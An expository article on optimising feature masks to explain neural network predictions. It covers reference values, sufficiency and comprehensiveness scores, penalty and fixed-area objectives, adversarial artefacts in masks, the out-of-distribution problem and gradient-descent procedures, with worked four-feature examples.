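# Optimising feature masks to explain neural network predictions

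## Masks and masked inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, into a prediction, such as the probability that the photograph shows a robin. It does this using a very large number of learned weights, and people can rarely tell from the weights which parts of the input the prediction depended on. One way to find out is to use a feature mask, which marks some parts of the input as kept and the rest as hidden. An analyst runs the network on the kept parts and compares the new prediction with the original. Finding a good mask is an optimisation problem in which the aim is either to keep little of the input while preserving the prediction, or to hide little of it while destroying the prediction.

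Masks belong to a wider family of explanation methods that simulate the removal of features and record how the model's behaviour changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*. Many of these give every feature a numerical score, whereas a binary mask selects a set of features.

### Features and reference values

A feature is a unit of the input that the analyst chooses to keep or hide, such as a pixel, a word, one reading at one time, or a group of these. For an input x with d features, the mask m is a vector with one entry per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 hides it. A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, while a continuous mask also allows values in between.

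Most networks cannot accept an input with a hole in it. An image classifier built for 224 × 224 pixels needs a number at every position, so something has to stand where the hidden feature was. That something is the reference value. If b holds the reference values for all features, the masked input is

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

with the multiplication done feature by feature. An entry of 1 gives back the original value, an entry of 0 gives the reference value, and 0.5 gives the point halfway between them. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use this formula for both texts and images, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, adopt it as the common notation for methods that perturb an input.

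For images, the usual starting point is *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which gives each pixel a mask value and tries three replacements for hidden pixels: an average colour, random noise, and a heavy blur. The blur version departs slightly from the formula because the mask value sets how strongly to blur each pixel instead of mixing two finished images. Given a photograph of a robin, the classifier should still predict "robin" when the blur covers the sky, but not when it covers the bird.

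For text, where the features are words, Brinner and Zarrieß use one mask entry per word, even where the language model splits a word into several pieces. Their reference value is the padding token, a filler symbol used to bring short texts to a common length. Padding appears next to every kind of content during training, so the model learns to treat it as uninformative. Words and padding tokens cannot be averaged directly, so the method mixes the vectors of numbers that represent them inside the network.

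*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) uses one mask entry for each measured quantity at each time step, so a record of ten quantities measured hourly for 48 hours has 480 entries. One of its reference values is the average of the same quantity over neighbouring times. If a patient's blood pressure reads 120, 180, 120, and the average covers one step on either side, the reference value for the middle reading is 140. A mask entry of 0 changes the 180 to 140, and an entry of 0.5 changes it to 160. Using an entry of 0 flattens the spike but leaves a plausible blood pressure, so it tests whether the spike mattered. A reference value of zero would test something else, and would also give the model an implausible blood pressure. Masked inputs are often off-distribution in this way, meaning unlike the model's training data.

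### What is enough, and what has to go

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, phrase two questions about a prediction as "what is enough to justify this prediction?" and "what must change to flip it?" Fong and Vedaldi turned each into an optimisation problem. In their "preservation game", they look for the smallest part of the image that keeps the class score high when everything else is removed. In the "deletion game", they look for the smallest part whose removal makes the score drop sharply.

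Whenever an input contains the same evidence twice, the features that are enough to preserve a prediction differ from those that must be removed to destroy it. If a film review contains two enthusiastic sentences, either may be enough for a positive prediction, but a mask must remove both to destroy that prediction.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, give the standard way of scoring a selection on each count. Write f for the probability that the model assigns to the class it originally predicted, and S for the selected features. Then

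sufficiency = f(x) − f(only S kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(S removed)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both measured as drops in probability. Despite its name, a sufficiency score should be low, ideally zero or below. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that little of the evidence was left outside the selection. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after the supposed evidence was removed.

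A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that preserves the prediction when none of its proper subsets does. Minimality is required because the whole input is always sufficient but explains nothing. Deciding whether a subset preserves the prediction requires a threshold. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) fix a number τ in advance and count a subset as sufficient if the model's output on the masked input is at least τ.

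Bassan and colleagues distinguish between subset-minimal explanations, from which no feature can be removed, and cardinally minimal ones, which have the fewest features possible. Every cardinally minimal explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation may have more features than a cardinally minimal one.

The literature on formal explanation defines "sufficient" more strictly. A set of features is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every value the other features could take. Masking tests only one reference value, or a few. A subset found by masking is therefore sufficient relative to b, and may not be sufficient for a different b.

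### Ways of finding a mask

Most methods in this field explain one prediction of a trained model at a time. They keep the model's weights fixed and fit a new mask to each input. The alternative is to train a selector, a network that outputs a mask for any input in one forward pass. Some selectors explain an existing model, while others form part of the predictor. DeYoung and colleagues describe a 2016 design of the second kind by Lei and colleagues, in which one network picks words from a text and another predicts from those words alone. In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) note that an explanation added after training leaves the model's accuracy intact but may only approximate what the model does, whereas a model built to explain itself can give an undistorted account but may predict less well.

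Checking every mask is practical only when there are few features. Each feature is either in or out, so d features have 2^d binary masks. Four features give 16 masks and twenty give 1,048,576, which is about where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for evaluating every subset. Fong and Vedaldi optimised their masks on a coarse 28 × 28 grid before enlarging them, and a grid of that size has 784 entries, or roughly 10^236 possible binary masks. Smarter search methods do not generally make it practical to find an exact solution either. Bassan and colleagues recount earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard for a single decision tree, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and that the problem is harder still for neural networks.

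One way round this is relaxation, which lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, so that small changes to the mask produce small changes in the output. Gradient descent can then search for a good mask. It starts from some mask, for instance one with every entry at 0.5, and computes how much the objective would rise or fall if each entry increased slightly. These d slopes form the gradient. The procedure moves all entries a small step in the direction that improves the objective, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Training a network works the same way, except that it adjusts the weights instead of a mask. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield all d slopes, so a step takes no more passes for fifty thousand features than for ten. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps per image. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) run 2,000 in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, where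 they optimise a mask at the full resolution of 224 × 224 pixels.

The backward pass requires access to the model's internals, but someone who can use a model only through a paid interface sees just its outputs. Carter and colleagues' method needs only those outputs. It hides features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least. The widely used methods LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE also need only outputs, and they score features by running the model on many masked inputs.

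### An example with four features

A model with four input features, A, B, C and D, is enough to show most of what goes wrong. It outputs 0.9 if C is present or if A and B are both present, and 0.1 otherwise. When no features are hidden, the output is 0.9. An output of at least 0.5 counts as preserving the prediction.

Keeping only C gives 0.9, and its only proper subset, the empty set, gives 0.1, so {C} is a minimal sufficient subset. {A,B} is also one, although it is twice the size, because keeping both features gives 0.9 and keeping either one alone gives 0.1. Ten of the 16 masks preserve the prediction, but only these two are minimal, because every sufficient set must contain either C or both A and B.

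To destroy the prediction, a deletion has to remove C and at least one of A and B. Removing only C leaves A and B in place, and the output stays at 0.9. Removing only A and B leaves C, and the output is again 0.9. The smallest successful deletions are therefore {A,C} and {B,C}. Adding or removing D never changes the output, whatever else is present.

| Selected features | Output with only these kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output with these removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
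|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {A,B} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {A,C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| {B,C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| {A} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {D} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the last two rows, A is indistinguishable from D on both measures, yet A is half of a sufficient pair and D is irrelevant. Removing any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so hiding features only one at a time would make every feature look irrelevant. Trędowicz and colleagues similarly note that the information in a pixel may be repeated elsewhere in the image.

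The minimal sufficient subsets and the minimal deletions that change the prediction determine each other. A deletion cannot change the prediction if it leaves a minimal sufficient subset intact, so it must remove at least one feature from every such subset. When those subsets are {C} and {A,B}, the minimal deletions are {A,C} and {B,C}. The same rule recovers the subsets from the deletions, since {C} and {A,B} are the only sets that share a feature with both {A,C} and {B,C} but would not if any member were removed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this relation in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* for the strict sense of sufficiency, in which the prediction must hold for every possible value of the other features.

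The sets are specific to one prediction, not to the whole rule. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applies the same rule, "(first and second) or third", to an input where only the first feature is switched on, so the output is negative. The only minimal sufficient set for this input contains the second and third features, and changing either one flips the result.

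Adding a feature never lowers the output in this example, but it can in a real network. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, assumes that adding features never breaks sufficiency, which makes it possible to confirm that a subset is minimal by removing its features one at a time. Real models can violate this assumption, since the word "good" alone may support a positive prediction that is lost when the neighbouring "not" is restored. The check then shows only that no single feature can be removed, and the subset may still contain a much smaller sufficient one.

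Even so, the four features are enough to reproduce three difficulties that recur with real models: noisy gradients, poor stopping points, and more than one correct answer.

A method that estimates its direction from a few random masks gets a noisy estimate. Suppose it draws {C,D}, with output 0.9, and {A}, with output 0.1. D then looks as helpful as C, and A looks harmful. More draws correct the error, but each one requires another run of the model.

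A search can also get stuck at a poor solution. If it changes one feature at a time and accepts only improvements, it cannot get from {A,B} to {C}, because hiding A or B ruins the prediction and adding C only makes the set larger. In the deletion version, the search may not start, because no single removal lowers the output.

Even a search that works perfectly can give different results on different runs. A search might start with all four features and hide each in turn if the prediction stays the same. If it tries A first, it ends with {C}, and if it tries C first, it ends with {A,B}. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes the same dependence on deletion order in methods with formal guarantees. A prediction can also have several minimal sufficient subsets outside toy models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a review where "Tastes good" and "Tastes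 refreshing" are each a minimal sufficient subset for the same prediction. For image classifiers, *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two minimal sufficient sets of patches per image when the sets could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch.

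## The objective and what fills the hidden positions

A search method optimises a single number, so the analyst has to combine a mask's size and its effect on the prediction into one objective. The way the analyst combines them affects which mask the search finds. The reference value that fills the hidden positions also affects the result, because every objective depends on the model's output for masked inputs.

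### Penalties for size and roughness

Fong and Vedaldi add the two together. With f for the probability of the class under study, their deletion game minimises

f(m·x + (1 − m)·b) + λ₁ · Σ(1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β

The first term is the class probability after masking. The second is λ₁ times the total amount the mask hides, summed over pixels. Covert and colleagues describe this sum (an L1 penalty) as a continuous stand-in for the number of hidden pixels (an L0 penalty). That number would measure size more directly, but it does not change when a mask entry moves from 0.5 to 0.4, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. The preservation game subtracts the class probability instead of adding it, and penalises kept pixels instead of hidden ones.

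The third term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask entries. With β = 3, Fong and Vedaldi's default, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 unit to the penalty. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 in four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.25³, or 0.0625. The term therefore favours masks with few boundaries and soft edges. Fong and Vedaldi also average the class probability over random shifts of a few pixels, so a mask scores well only if its effect survives slight misalignment with the image. These measures and the coarse grid on which they store the mask keep the search away from patterns that change the output without hiding anything relevant.

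### What the penalty weight decides

The weight λ₁ sets how much probability one feature is worth, and neither the model nor the input determines the right value. In the four-feature model of the previous section, keeping only C preserves the output of 0.9, so the preservation objective for {C} is λ₁ − 0.9. Keeping nothing gives −0.1. {C} is therefore the best mask for weights between 0 and 0.8, and above 0.8 the best mask keeps nothing. The deletion game requires removing two features to achieve the same change of 0.8, so above 0.4 its best mask removes nothing. At a weight of 0.5, the preservation game selects {C}, while the deletion game removes nothing.

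Suppose the model changes slightly, so that C alone gives only 0.7 while A and B together still give 0.9. The weight then determines which of two real explanations has the better objective. The table lists the preservation objective for three masks, where lower is better.

| Weight λ₁ | {A,B} kept | {C} kept | Nothing kept | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | {A,B} |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | {C} |
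| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | nothing |

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the 2017 objective for weighing model response, mask area and mask smoothness against each other when they have no common unit. Different weights give different masks "without a clear way of comparing them", so someone who sees only the winning mask cannot tell how much it reflects the model and how much it reflects the choice of weights.

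Their alternative is to fix the mask's size and optimise only the response. In the altered model, the best single feature is C (output 0.7) and the best pair is {A,B} (output 0.9). The analyst still has to choose between them, but can now do so by setting a minimum output. A minimum of 0.5 selects {C}, and a minimum of 0.9 selects {A,B}.

Fixing the mask size can also find masks that the penalised objective would not return at any weight. Suppose the best output is 0.1 with no features, 0.3 with one and 0.9 with two. One feature beats none only if the weight is below 0.2, and beats two only if the weight is above 0.6. No weight satisfies both, so the penalised objective never selects the one-feature mask.

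Choosing one size in advance is not enough, however, because the search selects that many features even if fewer would be enough. In the original four-feature model, four of the six possible pairs give 0.9, and one of them is {C,D}, although D is irrelevant. Fong and colleagues therefore repeat the optimisation at several sizes and select the smallest that reaches the required output.

### Extremal perturbations

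Fong and colleagues call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation. To hold the area at a fraction a of the image, they sort the mask entries from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list in which a fraction a of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the two lists.

With four features and a target of one kept feature, the target list is (0, 0, 0, 1). The mask (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) after sorting, and its loss is 0.06. A mask with 0.25 everywhere has a loss of 0.75, even though its entries add up to 1 and it would therefore have the correct size under an L1 penalty. The sorted comparison thus controls the total of the entries and also pushes them towards 0 and 1, without fixing which features get the ones.

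The area loss has its own weight, but the analyst does not have to balance it against anything. Fong and colleagues start the weight at 300 and double it twice during 1,600 steps, so that the mask meets the area target almost exactly. They expect the precise weight to have little effect on the result.

Fong and colleagues build the mask to be smooth instead of adding a smoothness penalty. Each entry of a small underlying mask spreads into a smooth bump, and every pixel takes the height of the tallest bump that covers it. Taking the maximum keeps an isolated 1 at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would average it down to an intermediate value. They prove that the finished mask cannot change more steeply than the bump does. During optimisation they use a softened maximum, because a strict one would pass the gradient back to only a few entries.

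They sweep over areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and require the class score to be at least as high as on the full image. The score is the network's raw output for the class, before conversion into a probability. On a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Across the ImageNet validation images, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the score rose consistently with area in 98.45 per cent of cases, up to the area selected for each image.

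This result concerns the best mask the search found at each area, so revealing a particular pixel may not help. Fong and Vedaldi had already found that blurring a box around a truck's rear bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

Fong and colleagues also infer that no mask smaller than the extremal one would reach the required score. This holds for the exact solution to their problem, but gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee an exact solution. The sweep also covers only six areas, so the true minimum may lie between two of them.

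### Random reference values and distortion

The objectives so far compare the original input with one masked version of it. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, instead fill the hidden positions with random values and average over the draws. If y is the input with the features in S kept and all others drawn at random, the expected distortion is

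D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²]

The task is to find the smallest S whose distortion is below a limit ε. The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from data compression, where the rate is the size of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after decompression. Here S is the compressed description of the input.

In the four-feature model, random filling lets the distortion distinguish A from D, which sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a single reference value could not do. Suppose each hidden feature is present with probability ½. If S contains only D, the output is still 0.9 whenever C is drawn, or A and B are both drawn, which happens in 5 of 8 cases. The output is 0.1 in the other 3 cases, so the distortion is ½ × 0.8² × 3/8 = 0.12, the same as for keeping nothing. If S contains only A, the output is 0.9 whenever B or C is drawn. It is 0.1 in the remaining 1 case in 4, so the distortion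 is ½ × 0.8² × 1/4 = 0.08. Keeping A lowers the distortion because some draws include B, and A and B together give 0.9 even without C.

The squared difference also treats a rise in the output as an error. The preservation game rewards a mask that raises the probability above its original value, as the porcupine mask raised the score, whereas distortion penalises that rise. Distortion therefore measures how well the mask reproduces the prediction, not how strongly it supports the class.

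To optimise the distortion, Macdonald and colleagues relax S to a continuous mask and minimise D(m) + λ·Σmᵢ, which reintroduces a penalty weight, λ. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) removes this weight by minimising distortion with the total size of the mask fixed, much as extremal perturbations fix the area. The expectation also has to be approximated. Macdonald and colleagues pass an approximate mean and variance through the network layer by layer, while other implementations average over a few random draws.

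They also prove that approximate answers are hard to find. For d binary features, the whole input is at most d times as large as the smallest adequate set. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. This worst-case result does not rule out good masks for ordinary inputs, but it means that a relaxed search has no useful bound on how oversized its answer may be.

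### Limiting information

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply the mask inside the network and measure its size in bits. If R is the output of an intermediate layer and ε is random noise, the later layers receive Z = m·R + (1 − m)·ε. The objective, as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) writes it, is to maximise

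I(Y; Z) − β · I(R; Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another, and Y is the target output. The first term rewards Z for retaining what the prediction needs. The second penalises everything Z retains, so the noise hides what the prediction doesn't need. This is an information-bottleneck objective because Z limits the information passing between the two halves of the network.

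The noise serves as the reference value. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) gives it the same mean and variance as the layer's normal output, so the next layer receives values of the usual magnitude even when noise replaces the entire output.

Measuring size in bits gives the scores a fixed zero, which a penalty on mask entries lacks. Schulz and colleagues point out that a region scoring close to zero bits was not necessary for the network's decision. Such a region may still be relevant, however. In the four-feature model, A and B can receive zero bits when C passes through the bottleneck, even though they would have been enough without C. On two image networks, Schulz and colleagues' method beat all ten alternatives in five of six comparisons.

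Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn (2025), in *Start Smart*, which is mainly about how to initialise masks, connect the bottleneck to rate-distortion. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If ŷ is the model's prediction and x̃ the masked input, they show that

E[KL(p(ŷ|x) ‖ p(ŷ|x̃))] = I(ŷ; x) − I(ŷ; x̃)

The mask has no influence on I(ŷ; x), so minimising the average divergence is the same as maximising the information that the masked input retains about the prediction. The proof requires that x̃ adds nothing about ŷ once x is known, which holds because x̃ is only a degraded copy of x. (Their proposition prints the two distributions in the opposite order. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the proof supports the order above.)

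The size terms match less exactly. Uendes and colleagues first approximate I(x; x̃) by the entropy of the masked input, arguing that x̃ stays close to x, and then approximate that entropy by the number of kept features. They acknowledge that the first step may fail when random noise fills the hidden positions, as it usually does in both frameworks.

Implementations also don't compute the exact quantity in the proven half. The equation uses p(ŷ|x̃), the best available prediction of the model's answer from the masked input, but implementations substitute the model's own output on x̃. The two may differ widely if the model was not trained on inputs like x̃.

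### How a mask can fool the network

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong prediction. Attackers find them by following the gradient of the network's output, and mask optimisation follows the same gradient. Mask optimisation can also create adversarial patterns, even though a mask can only mix the image with the reference values. Suppose a patch of sky has the constant value x and the reference value is b. The masked patch is b + m·(x − b), which is a picture of the mask in shades between b and x. If the mask has one free entry per pixel, gradient descent can produce any pattern in those shades.

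Fong and Vedaldi saw this happen in one photograph, where the optimised mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp shapes to the sky. In both cases the network no longer recognised the object, so the masks did well on the deletion objective without showing what the network had relied on. Constant colours and noise caused more trouble than blur because they allow sharper contrasts.

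In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) tested whether optimised masks could produce evidence for a class that was not in the picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and usually targeted the class that the network considered least likely. A trustworthy method should find no evidence for such a class. Without safeguards, the optimisation made all four networks tested predict the absent class for every image. For example, a masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a limousine with probability 1. Wagner and colleagues had made the attack easy by removing the size penalty and giving each colour channel its own mask, so the result shows that such failures are possible, not how often they occur in ordinary explanations.

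Their remedy prevents each neuron from responding more strongly to the masked image than it did to the original. During optimisation, the method discards gradients that would push a neuron past this limit. The success rate for classes absent from the image fell to 0.2 per cent on one network and to zero on the other three. Unlike total variation and coarse grids, filtering the gradients this way lets the mask follow details as thin as fence wires.

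The mask for the correct class, "agama", was much sparser without the filter than with it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered optimisation added structures that let it keep fewer pixels. If so, a smaller mask that preserves the prediction equally well can be a worse explanation, and the objective does not measure the difference.

A test that does not use masks can check what the masks suggest. With the filter on, masks for school buses preserved a lot of yellow, while masks for minivans preserved mostly edges, which suggested that colour mattered more for the buses. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of whole images. Only 8.3 per cent of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, against 83.3 per cent of the minivans. The sample was small, with 42 buses and 21 minivans.

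Fong and Vedaldi changed the reference value to test whether their masks depended on a quirk of blurring. They simplified masks optimised with blur into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 images using blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three, which would be unlikely if the masks had depended on such a quirk.

### The argument from unfamiliar inputs

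Even a mask without visible artefacts relies on the model's output for an input unlike its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters. Their argument has four premises:

1. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data about which features count as evidence.
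2. Masked inputs contain things that the training data did not, such as a placeholder token where a word should be.
3. On such inputs the model has had no data to learn from, so its output depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model prior, the tendencies that come from its design and training settings.
4. Explanations use the model's output on masked inputs, so the seed and the prior influence them as well.

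So the explanation means something different from what people think it means. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. They apply the same argument to sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with the placeholder token and compares the outputs. Every explanation therefore uses the model's output for an input containing only the placeholder. No training example contained the placeholder, so the model cannot have learned from the data what to output for it.

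An older objection, which Hase and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues, is that performance could fall after masking either because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues do not find this objection strong enough. They reply that the cause is clear for one trained model, because the analyst replaced some features and the prediction changed, and that if masked inputs had been familiar, it would have been a different model.

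The third premise is a matter of degree, since a classifier that still recognises a robin in front of a blurred sky is using what it learned about robins. The argument therefore shows that the seed and the prior contaminate explanations to some extent, but not how much. The amount depends on what fills the hidden positions.

### Five ways to hide a word

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement methods on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model, with different seeds, on each of two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They hid a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since they compared the methods with the same proportion of tokens hidden, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each replacement was to the model.

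| Replacement | What the model receives | Accuracy on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The token keeps its place, but the model ignores it | One of the two best |
| Placeholder token | A special token that stands for a missing word | One of the two best |
| Slicing out | A shorter text without the token | Up to 4.7 points below attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the token's vector | Up to 10.5 points below the placeholder (BERT, SST-2) |
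| Marginalising | Words proposed by a language model, with predictions averaged over several proposals | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The two best methods may work well because they hide positions in ways that BERT and RoBERTa already handle. Both models learned to fill in placeholder tokens during their initial training on general text, and both use attention masks to ignore padding.

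Marginalising came last even though it is the only method that fills the gaps with plausible text. Accuracy may be a poor measure of unfamiliarity here, because if marginalising replaces "wonderful" with "dull" in "the film was wonderful", the sentence looks normal and the model should change its prediction. The comparison was also uneven. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random masks per text for the other four methods, but used only one mask for marginalising because it was so slow.

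### Training the model on masked inputs

Choosing a better replacement reduces the problem, but Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on masked inputs, so that such inputs resemble its training data. For every example in a training batch, their counterfactual training adds a randomly masked copy with the same label. Each mask keeps 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens.

Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. On ordinary inputs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical trial reports, and one dataset showed no loss.

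The explanations often scored worse after this training. Hase and colleagues found that, for explanations chosen as the best of many random masks, comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points and sufficiency on SNLI worsened by 17. They conclude that the original scores were too easy to optimise because, with unfamiliar inputs, a search could readily find some subset of features that pushed the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

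The scores could also have fallen because the model now works differently. A model trained on texts with half or more of the words missing may learn to use whatever evidence remains. Removing the best evidence would then affect its predictions less, which would lower comprehensiveness.

The most obvious objection to counterfactual training is that it explains a retrained model rather than the original one. Hase and colleagues themselves argue, in reply to Hooker and colleagues, that a model familiar with masked inputs would be a different model. They address the objection by using the retrained model for the task itself, so that the masks explain the model that makes the decisions. This lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points. They contrast their approach with EVAL-X, which trains a separate model only to evaluate explanations, and whose results may not apply to the model in use. They also warn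 against preferring an ordinary model because it seems easier to explain, since its high explanation scores come from its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

The answer works for a developer who can still choose how to train the model, but not for an auditor who has to explain an existing model's decision.

The random masks used in training also differ from the optimised masks used as explanations. Optimisation selects exceptional masks, which may still be unlike anything in the training data of a model trained only on random ones. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this, but computing real explanations during training could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs. When they tried it to a limited extent, for example in the last pass through the data, the explanation scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models, which they took as a sign that robustness had improved less.

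### Recent work on reference values

With any fixed reference value, hiding a feature that already equals that value changes nothing, because x and b are the same at that position. If the reference is black, no mask can reveal that a classifier relies on a pure black patch. Sarpong and Commey similarly criticise zero as a default in gradient-based explanations because it conflates being important to the model with being nonzero. An average over the training data avoids extreme values, but the average of many realistic inputs may be highly atypical.

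*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reference value can decide which explanation method appears best. The study ranked more than 15 methods by the deletion metric, which hides pixels in order of claimed importance and records how quickly the class score falls. The ranking changed considerably with the reference value.

Even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, the ranking of features by importance can provably depend on whether they are set to zero or have noise added. Suppose one feature has value 10 and weight 1, and another has value 1 and weight 2. Setting each to zero changes the output by 10 and 2 respectively, so the first feature matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 to each changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so the second matters more. Both rankings are correct, because removing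 a feature and adding noise to it are different operations.

The insertion metric starts from an image made entirely of reference values and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable than the deletion metric's, but on average 80 per cent of its score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The same asymmetry probably affects masks. A preservation mask that keeps 5 per cent of an image replaces the other 95 per cent with reference values, while a deletion mask of the same size leaves most of the image intact.

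Picard and colleagues suggest that a reference value should both remove information and keep the input familiar to the network. None of the existing values they tested did both well. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when given an image made up only of reference values.

Generative models can fill the hidden positions with realistic content, and *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) combines such a model with the rate-distortion objective. Picard and colleagues object that realistic filling can conceal the shortcuts that explanations are supposed to expose. They use the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a mask hides the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the scene.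 The prediction stays the same, so the snow looks irrelevant. If the mask hides the dog, the model replaces it with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on.

*Optimising feature masks to explain neural network predictions* proposes computing a reference image for each network by optimising an image until the input to the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible, while holding the image's mix of coarse and fine detail at the average for natural images. On the paper's two measures, information and familiarity, this image offered a better compromise than the alternatives. It had an advantage, however, because both measures depend on the network's internal activity and outputs, and the procedure drives that activity towards zero.

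Other proposals let the reference depend on the input. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) learns the reference along with the mask, whereas earlier mask methods fix it in advance. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends the closest point on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two classes. It tested this with integrated gradients, a method that scores features by adding up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. The idea transfers poorly to image masks because, as adversarial examples show, the nearest boundary point can look almost identical to the original. Replacing an object's pixels with those of the boundary point would then leave the object visible.

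The best reference value also seems to vary between networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve reference values. Replacing zeros with uniform noise raised one of its quality scores from 0.591 to 0.618 on the image network EVA-02, but lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 on ResNet101.

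## Optimising a continuous mask by gradient descent

The most common way to find a mask that scores well on an objective is gradient descent on a continuous mask. The result depends on the initial mask, however, and may contain fractions that the analyst has to round to get a set of features.

### One run, step by step

A typical run goes like this:

1. Give every mask entry a starting value, often 0.5 or 1.
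2. Blend the input with the reference values according to the mask.
3. Run the model on the blended input and compute the objective.
4. Backpropagate, which is the backward pass that gives the slope of the objective for every mask entry.
5. Move each entry a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and keep it between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the objective stops improving or the planned number of steps runs out.
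7. Choose a cut-off, such as 0.5, and keep the features whose entries lie above it.

The model's share of the slope in step 4 has a simple form. Raising mᵢ moves the blended feature away from bᵢ and towards xᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to feature i)

This product is known as input-times-gradient. Some explanation methods compute it once, on the unmasked input, and report it as the explanation. Mask optimisation recomputes it at every step because the masked input keeps changing.

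There are two common ways to keep the entries between 0 and 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar clip them, so an entry that would reach 1.1 becomes 1. Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019), in *NeuroMask*, instead optimise a weight w that can take any value and use its sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−w), as the mask entry m. This slows entries down near 0 and 1, because the slope of the sigmoid is m(1 − m). The slope is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at m = 0.99, so the same small change in w moves an entry at 0.99 about 25 times less than an entry at 0.5.

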